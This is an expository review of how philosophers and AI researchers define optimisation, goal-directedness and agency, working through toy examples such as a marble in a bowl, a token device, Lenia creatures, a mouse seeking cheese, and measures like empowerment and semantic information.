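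In the case of the liver, he agrees that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, because people overcome many obstacles to earning money. But he rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimises, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what moves a car. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it leaves a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what an agent is. We often want to say that the person, rather than the liver or the bank, is trying to earn money, and the three conditions give us no basis for saying so.

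Filan later made the converse objection in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who are responsible for an act they could not have avoided. Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win while a champion, Shin Jinseo, stands unnoticed behind him. If Filan vanished or started playing terribly, Shin would take over and play even better. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, so he fails the removal test even though he is optimising for a win. The liver is the opposite case, since it passes the test without optimising for the result.

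Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, at least if the opponent is weak enough. But the definition only shows that the whole arrangement, including Shin, robustly leads to a win. It avoids the wrong answer about Filan only because it doesn't cover him separately. The arrangement would still robustly lead to a win if Filan played random moves until Shin replaced him.

Filan thinks a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. We can tell that gradient descent is optimisation because each step improves on the last. He wants to be able to recognise an optimiser from its code, since one purpose of a definition is to identify dangerous optimisers without running them. He acknowledges that he knows of no such definition.

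### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Philosophers had already spent decades on a very similar proposal. From about 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to explain goals in living things without appealing to minds or to causes in the future. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes Nagel's version, in which goal-directed systems have two main features. Plasticity means the system can reach its goal from different starting points and along different paths. Persistence means it adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. Plasticity corresponds closely to Flint's broad basin, and persistence to his requirement of robustness.

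Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If it rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the level is back to normal.

A marble in a bowl also has plasticity and persistence, because it reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a push. A pendulum that slows to a stop has them too. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel's solution, adapted from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, so that the value of one does not determine the value of another. It is not clear which variables he meant. Bedau tries several versions of the requirement, along with some related conditions, and finds that none of them works.

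| Extra condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since gravity and temperature both affect it |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
| The restoring forces also coordinate with each other | The kidneys and muscles do not qualify, since each responds only to the blood |
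| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbances | Most genuine cases do not qualify, because they work by matching corrections to disturbances |
| Any such match depends on how the system is put together | A marble in a bowl qualifies, because breaking the bowl ends the match |
| The link between disturbance and correction is complex and indirect | A pendulum can have any number of pointless complications |

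To illustrate the last point, Bedau describes a pendulum system that is very complicated but has no goal. The pendulum hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the length of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau concludes that goal-directedness also requires value. A marble's return to the bottom of a bowl benefits nobody, whereas finding grubs benefits a woodpecker. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's return would serve one of the animal's goals, even though it would roll exactly as before. If this is right, a system's motion alone cannot determine whether it has a goal.

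That would be a serious problem for any definition of agents by their steering, but the argument has weaknesses. People pursue many goals that benefit nobody, including themselves, and a torpedo that turns back towards the ship that fired it is still homing in on something. Bedau could reply that torpedoes usually benefit whoever fires them, and he claims only that value is part of the answer. His examples are more convincing as evidence that complexity does not create goals. Flint's scale measures how many disturbances a system can overcome, not how complex it is, and connecting a pendulum to the traffic on a bridge does not help the pendulum overcome any.

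Bedau also raises a problem about faults. Suppose a thermostat set to 20°C develops a fault and keeps the room at 35°C. It may do this with perfect persistence and plasticity, so on a purely behavioural account its goal is now 35°C, although we would normally say it is failing to reach its goal. One can reply that the broken thermostat does steer the room to 35°C, whatever its owner intended, but then this kind of fault no longer counts as a failure to reach a goal.

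Nagel preferred a behavioural account partly because we judge whether something has a goal by watching it, not by inspecting any program inside it. The biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed with him, and thought that a process in a living thing is goal-directed if an evolved internal program guides it. Okasha points out that how we recognise something may differ from what makes it what it is. Flint and Filan differ in much the same way as Nagel and Mayr, so Okasha's point applies to them too. Robust convergence could be excellent evidence that a system is an optimiser even if, as Filan suspects, being an optimiser depends on what happens inside the system.

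### Attractors that need energy

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, tries to keep the dynamical approach without counting a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning one that exists only while energy flows through the system. A living cell needs a constant supply of energy to maintain itself, whereas the marble needs none to stay where it is. He argues that such attractors explain all the features earlier writers associated with goals: reaching the same end from different starts, plasticity, persistence, negative feedback, and many parts acting together towards one result.

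The energy requirement excludes the marble but not every trivial system. A candle flame regains its shape after a draught, and the whirlpool above a bath drain re-forms after we put a hand through it. Both meet the requirement because they need a steady flow to keep going. Bedau uses the whirlpool as an example of something with no interests of its own, and it seems no more likely to have goals than the marble.

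The requirement may also exclude too much. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studies Lenia, a deterministic computer world made of a grid of cells. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule updates all the cells at the same time. Some patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Lenia has no variable for energy, so its creatures cannot have goals in Heylighen's sense, however they behave.

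Cool and colleagues blocked off parts of the grid so that nearby cells received no information from them. They tested four creatures in ten layouts, starting each one in 360 different directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blocked regions, although nobody had designed them to do so. The fourth usually died when it reached one. To find out why, the researchers placed small blocked patches at every point on each creature's body. Many of the creatures recovered their shape but then travelled in a new direction. The largest turns followed long recoveries from severe distortion, and the disturbances that caused them were close to ones that would have killed the creature.

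This suggests that the shape of a basin alone can produce something like avoidance. Whether the creatures count as robust also depends on how the target is described. They converge on a shape but not on a direction, so they are robust if the target is the shape, but not if it is the whole state of the grid. Cool and colleagues think a general measure of goal-directedness might place balls in bowls, Lenia creatures and people on a single continuum, though they leave open whether basins alone could provide that measure. Other researchers have formalised Flint's idea in the Game of Life, a simpler cellular automaton than Lenia.

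### Small targets, disorder and death

*The ground of optimization* sets no limit on the size of the target set. Suppose a device moves a token from 7 to 6 and leaves every other position alone. Its target contains seven of the eight positions, a reduction of about 0.2 bits. This is probably best called a very weak optimizing system, since any cut-off would be arbitrary. In other cases, there may be no target set. Flint admits that a person who wants money keeps moving toward more of it, with no final bank balance to settle on. Kosoy thinks that agents in general need a graded measure of success, such as a utility function, rather than a division of states into target and non-target.

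Flint requires optimizing systems to be physically closed, and he describes his tree by the arrangement of atoms in a sealed region 100 metres across. If the laws of physics are reversible, such a system can have a small target only in a coarse description, such as one that includes the size of the tree but not the motion of each air molecule. Whether something is an optimizing system therefore depends on the description we choose.

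Flint concludes that the universe as a whole is either not an optimizing system or an extremely weak one. It is moving towards maximum entropy, and no ordinary disturbance will stop it, but states at or near maximum entropy make up almost all the possible states, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. A sealed tree will also eventually decay into a uniform gas, so Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power or limiting the definition to a finite period.

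Death is a harder case. Flint says that a system dies when it crosses the edge of its basin, and so fails to reach its target. But death also looks like a target, since every tree eventually dies, however well we look after it. The requirement that a target be small again seems to exclude this for trees, because nearly all arrangements of a tree's atoms contain no living tree, but in Lenia the sizes are reversed. A living creature can be in any position and face any direction, while a grid on which everything has died has only one state, with every cell at zero. Many different states lead to that state, and a faint speck added to the blank grid fades away. Under Flint's conditions, a grid with a dying creature on it is therefore an optimizing system with the smallest possible target, and nothing in those conditions makes survival the goal and death the failure.

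### Whether every attractor should count

If all these attractors are optimizing systems, the concept may be too broad to be useful. Nagel refused to call such systems goal-directed because nearly every process would then have a goal, and calling something goal-directed would tell us nothing about it. Flint instead treats the ball in the valley as a weak case of optimization on a continuous scale, and *Defining optimization* also accepts attractors as optimizing systems.

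The concept excludes some things, including capped bottles, ideal satellites, idle tokens and playback devices. A concept can also be useful even if it applies to almost everything. Every ordinary object has a temperature, and it is still useful to know which ones are hot. But temperature puts objects in a definite order, and robustness often does not. A ball in a crater 100 kilometres wide will roll back from much further away than a woodpecker would travel to return to a tree, but the woodpecker can deal with many more kinds of obstacle. Variety should probably count for more than distance, but Flint gives no rule for counting kinds of obstacle, and the count will depend on how we describe them.

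The objection also relies on our confidence that a marble has no goal. Okasha observes that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they knew which things were goal-directed, apart from a few difficult cases, and tested their definitions against those judgements. If goal-directedness is not a single natural kind, a definition that includes the marble may be no worse than one that excludes it. The choice then depends on whether the broader class is worth studying. It probably is for someone who wants to understand convergence in general, but for someone who wants to know what makes a woodpecker an agent, a definition that includes the marble would leave most of that question unanswered.

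Kosoy objects in her review that if robust convergence were enough for optimisation, bacteria would be optimising for infection, and runaway global warming would be optimising for higher temperatures. She thinks agents also learn, which lets them steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one they are in.

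## Adapting when the consequences of action change

The device in the eight-position world returns the token to 3 whenever someone pushes it away. Suppose somebody swaps two wires in the motor so that the command to move left moves the token right. If the token is on 5, the device commands a move left, but the token goes to 6 and then to 7, and the device keeps pressing it against the end of the track. The device can correct a change in the token's position but not a change in what its commands do. A person at the controls would soon notice the token moving the wrong way and press the other button.

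This difference can distinguish goal-directed influence, which a system exerts on an outcome because of that outcome, from a side effect. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man who turns on a sprinkler to make his grass green. If the grass needed no water, he would probably leave the sprinkler off. Filan's liver also influences his bank balance, because good health helps him earn money. If good health stopped earning him money, his liver would keep working as before, but he might look for another job.

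### Influence without a goal

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence that does not mention goals. They called it empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*′)

Here *A* is the action, *S*′ is the later sensor state, and I(*A*; *S*′) is the information each carries about the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions of *A*. To calculate it, one sets the actions by intervention, because an action and a later state could otherwise be correlated only because they share a cause.

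When each action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Suppose the device's motor can move the token one step left, move it one step right or leave it alone. From 3, the device can move the token to any of the eight positions within four ticks, so it has 3 bits of empowerment over that period. From 0, it can reach only five positions, which gives 2.3 bits. These figures would be the same if the device brought every token to 3, drove tokens away from 3 or never used its motor, because the formula doesn't include the rule the device follows. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward.

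Klyubin and his co-authors first demonstrated the measure in a maze of 100 cells. An agent that can take five steps has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment, which means it can reach between 11 and 46 cells, depending on where it starts. If the agent can push a box, being able to see the box raises the agent's empowerment near it, even though the agent's actions have the same effects whether or not it sees the box. Seeing a box that can't be moved makes no difference.

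Salge and colleagues think of empowerment as a measure of preparedness. Most people, for example, would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, but acknowledge that such an agent will not seek a goal that leaves it with few options. If our device looked four ticks ahead and maximised its empowerment, it would keep the token on position 3 or 4, from which the token can reach the whole track. It would avoid position 7 even if its owner wanted the token there.

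*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a person can have a lot of influence over what happens and still be unable to reach any of their goals. In its example, a person has three steps in which to reach one of four goals. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of them reaches a goal. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the person go to any goal at any step. This allows only 13 sequences, or 3.7 bits, but the person can always reach the goal they want. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would block the goals and leave the switches working.

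In another of their examples, an interface gives the person whichever of two goals they are not pursuing. The outcome gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal, the same as with a normal interface, but the person's chance of achieving it falls from 90% to zero. The calculation assumes that the person carries on as before, whereas someone who knew about the swap would pursue the other goal to get the one they wanted.

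### Agents as difference-makers

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, nevertheless builds an account of agents on difference-making. The "six birds" are six processes by which, in his wider theory, stable large-scale objects arise. He distinguishes agenthood, which is being a lasting object with actions available to it, from agency, which is the power of those actions to change what happens outside. An agent has to meet three conditions:

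1. It has a set of safe states in which it can remain. From each of them it can afford some action whose possible results all lie within the set.
2. A coarse description of it is stable. If we find the description most likely to apply a few ticks later, and then repeat the step from there, the description does not change again.
3. The action sequences it can afford have positive empowerment over something outside it.

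Tsiokos tests these conditions in a simulated world where a system moves around a ring, suffers internal damage and draws on a budget to act. In his main comparison, the system has 64 safe states if it can repair itself and none if it cannot. Median empowerment over two steps is 1.66 bits when the effect of a move depends on its timing, so that the order of moves matters, and 1.12 bits when the effect doesn't depend on timing. Over a single step, median empowerment is the same in both cases.

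The evidence for the stability condition is less consistent. In one experiment, adding repair cuts the share of unstable descriptions from 100% to zero. But in the main comparison, a third of descriptions are unstable in the full system, while none are unstable in the system without repair. The set-ups differ, but the results make it hard to accept repair as a general explanation of stability.

Tsiokos also describes two ways to mistakenly attribute agency to a system. A system with only one available action may move a lot, but its empowerment is zero. And if an outside clock determines what happens next, a modeller who mistakes the clock for the agent's action will calculate 1 bit of empowerment instead of zero. This warning is useful only if we already know which variable is the action, and he acknowledges that he assumes this rather than discovering it. He also says that empowerment is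 not a theory of goals, since an agent can have a lot of it and still be "aimless".

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock that fits a pipe by accident does not meet this definition.

The definition uses causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Arrows run from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

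These three are object-level variables, which describe what happens in a single trial. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on the variables that point to it. The mechanism behind the mouse's choice is its decision rule, or policy. The other two mechanisms are how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is.

If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

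0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds only 30% of the time. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap and the mouse should go left. More generally, if *p* is the chance of keeping its footing and *q* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right is better by

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

The advantage of going right is 0.4 in the original case. It becomes negative if the cheese moves to the other side, or if the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, but not if both happen. Small changes may also leave right as the better choice. If the mouse kept its footing only 60% of the time, going right would still be better by 0.16, so an experimenter who made only this change would see no adaptation even in a perfectly rational mouse.

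An experimenter can intervene at either level. Putting the mouse on the left by hand in one trial is an object-level intervention, and the mouse cannot change its decision rule in response. Moving the cheese's usual place in every trial is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse can learn about it. Flint's perturbations, such as pushing the token, are mostly object-level, while swapping the motor's wires is a mechanism intervention.

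The comparison also works in a deterministic world. If the ice never made the mouse slip, the mouse would learn to go right every time if the cheese was always on the right, and left if it was always on the left. Both of these worlds can be fully deterministic, because we only have to ask whether the mouse's decision rule differs between them, not whether the mouse could have acted differently in either one. This avoids the infinite scores that optimisation power gives in a deterministic world, although it still compares the actual world with another one.

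### Finding decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for finding agents when we know a system's variables but not which of them are decisions or goals. For each pair of variables, including the mechanisms, an experimenter varies one while holding everything else fixed and checks whether the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but further experiments show that only the cheese is a goal.

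| What changes | Extra condition | Does the mouse's rule change? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese is usually on the other side | None | Yes | The rule depends on the cheese |
| The ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way | None | Yes | The rule depends on the ice |
| The ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way | Getting the cheese no longer depends on position | No | Position is only a means to the cheese |
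| The cheese is usually on the other side | The mouse's choice no longer affects its position | No | The mouse was responding because its choice had consequences |

A response is "terminal" if it remains when the experimenter cuts the supposed goal off from everything it affects, but disappears when they cut the supposed decision off from everything it affects. If one variable's mechanism responds terminally to another's, the first variable is a decision and the second is a goal. The procedure assigns decisions and goals to the same agent if terminal responses connect them.

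The procedure is guaranteed to find the correct decisions, goals and agents under five assumptions:

1. Different agents have separate goals, and each agent's decisions and goals are connected by causal paths from the decisions to the goals.
2. Every agent always chooses the best available policy.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies picks among them in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond terminally.
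5. An experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

These conditions are demanding. People often fail to choose the best policy, and assumption 4 comes close to assuming that only an agent can pass the test. Kenton and colleagues show that the procedure can find real decisions under weaker conditions, but it may then also identify decisions where there are none.

They also describe what happens when assumption 1 fails. If a robot and a person share a goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent. It also overlooks an agent that can advance its goal only by changing how another agent decides, for example by making a threat.

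The tests can nevertheless reveal goal-directed influence that a designer has missed. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers built the model from data on past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the model, which would change the recommendations. The system's influence on opinions is then goal-directed by this test.

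### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose we alter a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is too cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A policy learned through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) is generally not an agent either, because once training stops and the policy is frozen, changing what its actions do no longer changes the policy.

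But if the thermostat's designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed a different thermostat. Retraining the program in the altered environment would also have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat or frozen policy as an agent when they include the process that created it. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

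It does help with the rock in the pipe. A plumber who cut an identical rock to fit the pipe would have cut a larger one if the pipe had been wider. Both rocks block the water equally well, and only their histories explain why we would say that the plumber's rock is there to block it.

The wider boundary, which includes the process that created a system, is less helpful for finding what is steering the world now. Suppose the designers of a homing torpedo die before anyone fires it. Nobody is left to redesign it if its rudder is reversed, but with a working rudder it still turns towards its target and corrects for disturbances. Similarly, the creation process may explain why a thermostat has its particular target, but the thermostat and heater keep the room at that temperature. The wider boundary would also make a clock together with its maker count as an agent, but we learn little from this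 because the clockmaker was already an agent. We learn more when the creation process is not obviously an agent, as with natural selection or the training of a program.

MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, which makes the choice of boundary less important. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. They propose to measure how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes. They also point out that a language model can learn some things from its prompt, the text it is given. A frozen policy may therefore be able to adapt if it can take in the right information while running.

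This makes it hard to say what counts as changing a policy. Suppose we improve the eight-position device so that it reverses its commands whenever a move takes the token further from 3. It can now cope with the swapped wires, but one could say that it still has the same policy of reversing commands that make things worse. Whether the policy has changed depends on whether we treat the device's memory as part of the policy or as information the policy uses. In the mouse example, Kenton and colleagues settle this by letting the mouse learn only between trials and treating its decision rule as fixed within each one.

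### How the future can influence the past

*Saving Time* (Garrabrant, 2021) describes agency as "time travel". An agent models the consequences of its possible actions and chooses between them on that basis, so in a sense the consequences cause the action that leads to them. Nothing physical travels backwards in time, because the agent chooses using an abstract model of the consequences, before the actual consequences occur.

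Earlier trials lead the mouse to expect cheese on the right, so it goes right and usually gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow from the mechanism behind the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. This arrow runs against the order of events within a trial, and they note the similarity to Garrabrant's idea. The arrow connects lasting features of the set-up, so it does not imply that eating the cheese causes the earlier choice.

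The mouse's choice depends on what it expects, so if somebody moves the cheese today without warning, the mouse still goes right. Its expectation is reliable only while the cheese stays in its usual place. Saying that the future influences the past is therefore a little misleading.

The two accounts also differ over what an agent needs. Garrabrant's account requires a model of the future, but natural selection adapts organisms to their surroundings without one. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that an agent must have a causal model to adapt. This would bring the accounts closer together, but its implications for natural selection are unclear.

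Garrabrant doubts that existing causal graphs can express his idea properly. An agent's model is a coarse version of the actual consequences. Since the exact consequences determine the coarse version, the natural arrow runs from the exact to the coarse, but he needs the coarse version to come first. A graph could include two copies of the coarse version, one before the action and one after the consequences, but he sees nothing to stop us from swapping them.

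### What the test needs from an experimenter

To test whether a system adapts, we first have to choose which variables to model. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the procedure identifies the mouse's position as its goal. If we leave out the mouse's choice instead, the procedure identifies its position as the decision. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If the man's sprinkler breaks, he is no longer an agent in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he may still be free to walk around his garden.

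The experimenter must also be able to change how actions lead to outcomes. This is fairly easy in a small maze or a computer simulation, but much harder for a government or an ecosystem. Even measuring the mouse's decision rule exactly would take an infinite number of trials. Kenton and colleagues suggest using thought experiments as well as real ones, but the answer then depends on what we already believe about how the system works.

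Finally, the system needs some way to detect the change. A mouse will keep going right if it cannot learn, or if it has had too few trials since the cheese moved, so a failure to respond does not show that a system is not an agent. We can tell a person that something has changed. A thermostat has no way to detect that its heater now cools the room, though its designers might find out and replace it. Whether the thermostat passes the test therefore depends on whether we count the designers' discovery as the system's own.

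## Survival as a system's own goal

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, but only the people in the room care about the temperature. Under definitions based on steering, any target that a system reliably reaches can count as its goal, even if a designer imposed it or an observer ascribed it to the system afterwards. One tradition in biology and cognitive science starts instead from an outcome that matters to the living thing itself, its continued existence. An organism that stops taking in energy and repairing itself falls apart, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else wants.

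The goal of survival gives a system its own standard of failure, which steering alone does not provide. The faulty thermostat that keeps a room at 35°C fails only because its owner wanted a different temperature. A bacterium that reliably swims away from food fails by its own standard, because it will starve.

### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

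1. Individuality: the system itself creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings.
3. Normativity: it does so according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail.

Their argument for the first condition is a regress. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to mark it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell avoids the regress because its chemical reactions build a membrane that holds the reactions together. It follows that some individuals must exist independently of observers, but not that every agent must be one of them.

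The second condition is hard to make precise. We cannot simply ask where the energy comes from, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can we always rely on statistical measures of influence, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment, then

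d*S*/d*t* = F(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = G(*S*, *E*)

These equations treat both sides alike. The asymmetry arises because F and G both depend on further conditions, and the agent can sometimes alter one of those conditions. For example, a diver's muscles end the contact with the ground, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The authors admit this account is incomplete.

Norms apply to a cell because it can fail to keep itself alive, but not to a planet, which cannot fail to move according to the law of gravity. The table applies the conditions to particular interactions, so a person with a tremor may still be an agent in other interactions.

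| Interaction | Individual | Active source | Own norm | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas held in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing beneficial passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full definition describes a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The system must also regulate its interaction with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of these processes. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for networks of habits or patterns of brain activity as well as chemical networks, so an agent need not be alive.

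Suppose the device in the eight-position world has a battery that charges only while the token is on 3. The battery powers the movements that keep it charged, and this mutual support seems to meet part of the definition. The device would probably still fail, because Barandiaran and colleagues exclude regulation by a part that applies a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole, and the stored number 3 is such a norm.

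Survival is also a crude standard if it only distinguishes alive from dead. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) argues that an account of norms must allow for failures from which a system can recover, and must connect the processes that set a norm with those that follow it. In a bacterium, roughly speaking, metabolism makes food good for the cell, and swimming gets the cell to the food.

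### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn the link between information and survival into a measurement. It has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time and a distribution of starting states.
2. Define the system's viability as minus the entropy of its state at the end of the period.
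3. Make a second version of the starting distribution in which the system and its environment are uncorrelated, by replacing *p*(*x*, *y*) with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). Here *x* is the state of the system and *y* the state of the environment.
4. Let both versions run under the same rule.
5. Subtract the viability of the scrambled version from that of the actual one.

If *H* is the entropy of the system's final state, the result is

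Δ*V* = *H*(scrambled) − *H*(actual)

There are far more ways to arrange atoms into something dead than into something alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate puts the ratio of all arrangements to living ones at around 2 to the power of 46 million. A system with high entropy, meaning that its state is spread over many possibilities, is therefore very unlikely to be alive.

In a simple example, an organism's food is equally likely to be in either of two places, A or B. The organism always expects the food in the correct place, and it has time to visit only one. If it finds the food, it ends up in one particular state. If not, it starves, and the wind scatters its remains into one of 1,024 equally likely arrangements, so its final state has an entropy of 10 bits. In the scrambled version, the organism still expects A half the time and B half the time, but its expectation is independent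 of where the food is.

| What the organism does | Final entropy, actual | Final entropy, scrambled | Value of its information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes where it expects food | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| Always goes to A | 6 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Goes to the other place | 10 bits | 6 bits | −4 bits |

The 6 bits consist of one bit for whether the organism starves and an average of 5 bits for the state of its remains. The last organism has perfect information but uses it to avoid food, so scrambling the information improves its chances of survival.

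The organism might also have 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. To separate these from the useful bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert partially scramble the correlations by merging some states of the environment so that the system cannot distinguish them. They then look for the scrambling that preserves the least information without changing the system's viability. In this example, it preserves one bit out of 1,001. They call the remaining information semantic information, and suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information.

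They also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contained food. Knowing the exact place takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but only about 1.4 bits were semantic, because the agent could immediately eat food in any of the three middle places. Scrambling all the information reduced viability by 22.1 bits. When the agent instead moved away from food, scrambling increased viability by 13.7 bits. The size of these figures depends largely on the 100 bits of entropy that the model assigns to a dead agent.

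The same comparison distinguishes food-storing birds from rocks and hurricanes. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would last about as long as before. A hurricane moved over another warm ocean would behave much the same for the next hour. But birds that have stored food for the year would be more likely to die in an unfamiliar forest, because their memories would no longer match where the food is.

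### What scrambling compares

Scrambling works in a deterministic model. In the two-place example, the exact state of the wind determines how the remains end up arranged, so every complete starting state has only one future. The scrambled version includes states in which the organism expects A and the food is at B, and the ordinary rule determines what happens next. Nobody has to suppose that the organism could have acted differently, or choose a replacement for it.

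But the comparison still needs a range of starting states. If the organism always expects food at A and the food is always there, the two are uncorrelated because neither varies. Scrambling then changes nothing and the measure gives zero, although the organism still needs its expectation to find the food. Like a finite score in bits, the result describes what happens across many cases.

The measure also depends on what counts as continuing to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, which seems to make the measure depend on an outside observer again. They reply that viability, unlike most utility functions, applies to any physical system, and that survival is almost always necessary for achieving anything else over time. They also hope that one could derive the viability function from the system's dynamics. For now, low entropy is an imperfect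 substitute for survival. A system could keep its entropy low without keeping its identity, since, as they point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. It could also keep its entropy low without staying alive, as a bird frozen solid would.

The battery-powered device shows the same problem. Because it senses the token as it goes, we would use a second version of the measure, which scrambles the information flowing into the system over time. Without that information, the device would often let its battery run flat. But a device with a flat battery may be no more disordered than a charged one, so the loss of viability might be tiny. We could instead define viability as the probability that the battery is charged, but then we have decided what survival means for the device. If the device had an ordinary power supply, the token's position would make no difference to whether it keeps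 running, so the information would have no value however well the device steered.

### Anticipation and self-determination

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) distinguishes four conditions: autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends towards states that keep it viable. It is an agent only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of events that have not yet happened, so staying alive by compensating for disturbances is not enough for agency. A system is open-ended if it can change what it can sense, do and count as success.

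They criticise Barandiaran and colleagues for treating robust persistence as agency, pointing out that flames, hurricanes and thermostats all show stable or recurrent behaviour. The criticism is partly unfair, because the 2009 definition already requires active regulation and norms that arise within the system, and a thermostat has neither. The more substantial difference is anticipation. A bird may store food before it is hungry, whereas a wound heals only after an injury.

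But López-Díaz and Gershenson understand anticipation broadly. It does not require a separate predictor, only an internal organisation that the system itself maintains and revises, and through which its past biases what it does next towards survival. Much of the behaviour of a bacterium might qualify. They propose to test for it with the quantity

AMI = L(*A* | *S*, *E*, *H*, *V*) − L(*A* | *S*, *E*, *H*, *V*, *I*)

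Here L is the error in predicting the system's action *A* from what it senses (*S*), its environment (*E*), its history (*H*) and its viability (*V*). The second term adds internal variables, *I*, that are supposed to represent possible futures. If adding them reduces the error, the action may depend on anticipation. But an internal coin flip that determined the action would also reduce the error, without involving any anticipation. The paper therefore also calls for an experiment that disrupts these variables and checks whether the system copes worse with new conditions, and it presents the index as a first step towards an experimental programme.

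Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, move further from self-maintenance by trying to explain how an agent starts an action rather than how it keeps itself going. They describe four levels of agency, from lowest to highest: pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism", in which the agent's own laws help to determine what it does.

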